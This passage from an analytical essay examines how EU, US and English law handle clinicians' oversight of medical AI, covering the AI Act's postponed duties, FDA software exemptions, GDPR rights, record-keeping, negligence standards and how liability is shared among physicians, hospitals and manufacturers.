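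According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the EU, the FDA and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. But Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight in proportion to the system's risk, autonomy and setting, not approval of each output. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, read it as prohibiting full automation where the risk is too high, but note that it gives little detail on how people should exercise oversight. A department that lets an AI file clear X-rays under standing delegation could plausibly comply if a trained person, not necessarily the radiologist on duty, can stop the program and reverse its reports.

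These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now start on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. For uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency triage, they start on 2 December 2027. A hospital may therefore have to arrange oversight for its triage software eight months earlier than for its X-ray software.

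The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus itself, also allows the European Commission to limit duties under the AI Act where the law on a product already gives equivalent protection. This should not affect Article 14, because European law on medical devices currently has no specific requirement for human oversight. But the Omnibus weakens a general duty to train staff. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy", but now only have to take measures to support its development. The separate duty to choose trained people to oversee high-risk systems remains.

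In December 2025 the Commission proposed a further reform that could matter more, under which the AI Act would apply to medical devices only to a limited extent, as the law firm Osborne Clarke explains. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee took a negotiating position that backed removing overlapping requirements, but it also wanted medical institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. Hospitals therefore know when Article 14 is due to apply to their devices, but not whether it will still apply in its present form.

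### Access to reasons

In the United States, a physician's ability to check the AI's reasons helps determine whether the FDA regulates the software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices. To qualify, the software must give its recommendations to a health professional and enable her to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them. It must also not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. The program that misread the smoker's X-ray could therefore never qualify, even if it came with a clear explanation of its results, but a program that suggests a drug from his written record might.

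The FDA revised its guidance on this test in January 2026. It had expected exempt software to offer a professional several options. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A physician should still be able to find out in plain language what data the software uses, how it reaches a recommendation and how well it has performed. Software for time-critical decisions fails the test because the physician would not have time to review the basis for its recommendation.

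The exemption replaces the regulator's check with the physician's. But the test is whether the software lets physicians check its output, and nobody has to find out whether they do so or whether they notice errors when they do. In the experiments on explanations, physicians who could see the AI's reasons were little or no better at rejecting its wrong answers. If the same is true of exempt software, physicians will review and accept some errors that the regulator never checked for.

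A physician's involvement can weaken patients' own rights to reasons for a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, protects people from significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Where such decisions are allowed, patients can usually obtain human intervention. But according to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, the article does not apply if a professional already takes part in the decision, because the decision is then not based solely on automation. A physician who confirms the AI's output without reading it could therefore remove this protection and give the patient nothing in return.

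The EU's Court of Justice has partly closed this gap. In a 2023 case about credit scores, it held that an automated score can count as the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A patient could argue that a hospital draws as strongly on an AI that its physicians almost never overrule. The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only for uses it lists separately. These include emergency triage but not most medical devices, so the right would not help the smoker.

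### Proof of real review

A signature does not show that anyone read the case. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* therefore argues that institutions should specify who reviews an AI-assisted decision, when they review it, what information they have, what authority they have to reverse it, and how they document the review. Without these details, according to the paper, human review may satisfy the procedure but leave the AI's influence largely unchanged.

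Under the AI Act, hospitals will have to monitor high-risk systems and keep their automatic logs for at least six months. If the log records when a radiologist opened and confirmed each report, a reviewer can see that she confirmed one after four seconds, but not how she used the time if she took 40. Cancer can also take longer than six months to come to light. If the smoker's tumour is found a year later, the log may be gone unless another law or the hospital's own policy required keeping it longer.

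*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains that English courts give hospitals a reason to keep better records. In one case, the court judged a deaf worker's evidence more generously because the employer had failed to take mandatory noise measurements. In another, the court declined a patient's request to draw conclusions from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it. Berz expects courts to reason similarly about AI. If a hospital deletes the AI's outputs or does not record how its clinicians weighed them, a judge may resolve the uncertainty against the hospital, though the patient would still have to prove her case.

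Berz wants the record to include the clinician's interpretation as well as the AI's output. For the smoker, a note such as "compared with film from three years ago, shadow unchanged" would be good evidence that the physician reviewed the case, since she could hardly have written it without looking. But if the software drafts the note, she could sign it without checking the comparison herself.

### At fault for following, at fault for rejecting

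*Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* (Aiersilan, 2026) describes how physicians may be liable both for relying on a wrong AI recommendation and for failing to use an accurate AI. Berz examines how English courts might decide each claim. These courts do not hold a physician negligent merely because her decision turned out badly. Under a 1957 ruling, *Bolam*, she is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did. A 1997 ruling, *Bolitho*, adds that this opinion must have a logical basis.

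Suppose that the smoker's physician followed the AI, wrote "no follow-up", and the tumour spread. If a body such as NICE, which issues guidance for the English health service, had recommended the program for cases like his, Berz would start by treating her reliance on it as reasonable. She would lose this advantage if she had ignored a warning in the instructions, used the program for a kind of patient it was never tested on, or overlooked clinical evidence against its answer, such as a long-term smoker's persistent cough. Berz adds that the physician may have a duty to investigate further where an error could be grave and the AI gives no discernible reason for its answer.

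An AI's explanation can also count against the physician. Berz suggests that she may be liable if a heat map pointed to a region that did not fit the AI's diagnosis and she failed to check by other means. Yet when Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians heat maps that revealed a model's bias, the maps did little to restore their accuracy. A court that knows what went wrong may still find the clue obvious when it sees the map. The heat map the hospital provided would then add more to the physician's liability than to her control.

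A physician may reject AI advice that turns out to be right. Berz finds no general duty to follow AI in current English law, even where it is more accurate on average. A patient would have to show that the AI's advantage was decisive for this case and this doctor, who may be better than average. In her proposal, a duty can arise only if regulators have approved the tool, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and the physician can understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation. Even then, departing from the advice is not automatically negligent, but the physician has to give a reason beyond "mere unease", for example that the patient refused or fell outside the group the tool was designed for.

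An example in Berz's paper helps show why accuracy alone is a poor basis for a duty. A mammogram test detects 90 per cent of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9 per cent of healthy women. Among 1,000 women without symptoms, about 10 have cancer. The test flags nine of them, along with about 89 healthy women, so only one flagged woman in 11 has cancer. A physician is therefore right not to tell a flagged woman that she probably has cancer, but one who ignores the flag accepts a one-in-11 chance that she has an untreated cancer, and would probably be held responsible.

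Berz also uses a formula from an American judge, Learned Hand, as an aid to thinking rather than as English law. A precaution is worth taking if its burden, B, is smaller than the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose re-reading an X-ray costs £5 and missing a tumour causes a loss of £200,000. If re-reading would catch a missed tumour in one of every 1,000 films that the AI clears, it prevents an expected loss of £200 per film, and skipping it looks careless. If it would catch one in every 100,000, it prevents an expected loss of only £2 per film, which is less than the £5 cost. The physician can't tell which rate applies unless the manufacturer or hospital gives her error rates for patients like hers. Berz therefore regards this information as a precondition for any duty to use the tool.

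Her account moves some of the burden from the physician to the institutions that endorse a tool, but a physician who departs from an endorsed tool still has to explain why. Pozzi and colleagues criticise this asymmetry on ethical grounds. Her account is also a proposal based on older cases, and it excludes generative systems such as chatbots, which physicians can most easily ask for reasons.

### Who absorbs the blame

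Giorgetti and colleagues imagine a clinic that buys an AI that performs better than humans and has its physicians review the AI's outputs instead of fully examining patients themselves. Because reviewing is quicker, the clinic also gives them more patients. They soon have so little time that most of them accept whatever the AI proposes. When a patient is harmed, the physician was formally in charge, but the clinic designed the work and the manufacturer designed the program. Giorgetti and colleagues call a human in this position a "liability sponge", a term they borrow from the researchers Elish and Hwang, because the human takes the blame for the machine's mistakes and shields everyone else.

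Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, reaches a similar view from American law. Regulators and hospitals can do some of the work of ensuring that AI is safe, but they leave much of it to the individual clinician. Price calls this "a hefty burden" and cites a growing body of research finding that physicians are poorly prepared for it. In his view, the idea that final responsibility belongs to the physician does not fit well with how medicine now works. Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop*, goes further and calls human oversight "symbolic reassurance", partly because clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from properly questioning the AI's output. Training is an incomplete answer, since *The Misguided Expectations of Human Overseers in AI in Healthcare* argues that constant digital literacy courses add to physicians' load and create a false sense of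 security.

The law can divide damages among several parties, and a physician's employer or insurer often pays her share, which weakens the financial part of the objection. She may still face a disciplinary complaint, damage to her reputation and the distress of knowing that she signed. Utah's waiver for clinicians who are only the named prescriber is unusual because it protects a physician's licence when she took no part in the decision.

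A serious reply to the objection is that physicians who carry less of the liability may check less carefully. Parsons and Rodman's case for accountability depends on the clinician having something to lose. In the example above, re-reading a film takes £5 worth of effort and prevents an expected loss of £200. A physician who bears all of that loss, or even a tenth of it (£20), has reason to re-read the film. If she bears only 2 per cent (£4), she is better off clicking without re-reading it.

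But the threat of liability improves only what a person can change. A physician who has 72 seconds per case cannot give herself more time, but the clinic can, and it has a reason to if it bears most of the £200. It therefore makes most sense for each party to be liable for what it controls, with the physician's share large enough to make checking worthwhile. If she had ten minutes and an earlier film on the screen but did not look at it, the fault is largely hers.

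The American Medical Association's policy is likewise that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm, and that anyone who mandates the use of an AI in a way that prevents physicians from reducing its risks should be liable for the result. The EU has moved some way in the same direction. It withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, but its revised rules on defective products cover software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient can then claim against the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless, but must still show that the product was defective.

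Aiersilan proposes treating the AI and the physician as a single responsible party. This describes joint decisions well, but a court cannot collect damages from the AI or suspend its licence. Unless a law assigns the AI's share of the responsibility to the hospital or the manufacturer, it will probably fall to the physician. Aiersilan also wants hospitals to protect clinicians who override a flawed recommendation. That protection would be more useful if it covered every reasonable override, because the physician doesn't know at the time whether the recommendation is flawed.

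### Four conditions, and the rules that secure them

According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen (2026) set out four conditions a clinician needs for her judgement to protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and a practical ability to intervene. They want institutions to build these conditions into every stage from the system's purchase to its retirement, instead of relying on individual vigilance. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, cites the same conditions and adds that patients need to know about the AI and be able to reach a human who can change the decision.

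Authority and the ability to intervene are easy to confuse. A radiologist may have the right to reverse the AI's report on the smoker but be unable to because the letter went out before the report appeared on her screen. The table shows which conditions each rule secures.

| Rule | Knowledge | Time | Authority | Ability to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (for medical devices from August 2028) | Yes | No, beyond a general duty to give overseers "necessary support" | Yes | Yes |
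| US test for exempt software | Partly: the basis of the recommendation must be open to review | Partly: excludes software for time-critical decisions | Assumed | Assumed, since the software only advises |
| California's SB 1120 | Of the patient's case, not of the AI | No | For the insurer's reviewer | Yes, since the AI cannot deny care by itself |
| Arizona's HB 2175 | No | No | For the insurer's medical director | Yes, before a denial |
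| American Medical Association policy (not binding) | Partly: a physician able to do the task without AI | No | Yes | Yes |
| World Medical Association statement (not binding) | Partly: a physician reviews the output | No | Yes | Partly: through that review |
| English negligence law, as Berz interprets it | Required before any duty to follow the AI | No | Assumed | Assumed |

None of these rules sets a minimum time for the physician's review. The American test comes closest because it accounts for medical tasks too urgent to allow review, but it doesn't account for the length of the physician's queue. A program for non-urgent decisions can therefore pass the test and still be used in a clinic that gives physicians 30 seconds per decision.

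Giorgetti and colleagues recommend giving physicians adequate time to evaluate the AI's outputs. A regulator could make this enforceable by requiring each hospital to state an hourly limit on the outputs a physician may review, and to show from its logs that physicians stay within it. The right limit would differ for mammograms and repeat prescriptions, and hospitals could find it by planting errors and checking whether physicians catch them. Many hospitals would resist a limit, since it would use up part of the time they bought the AI to save.
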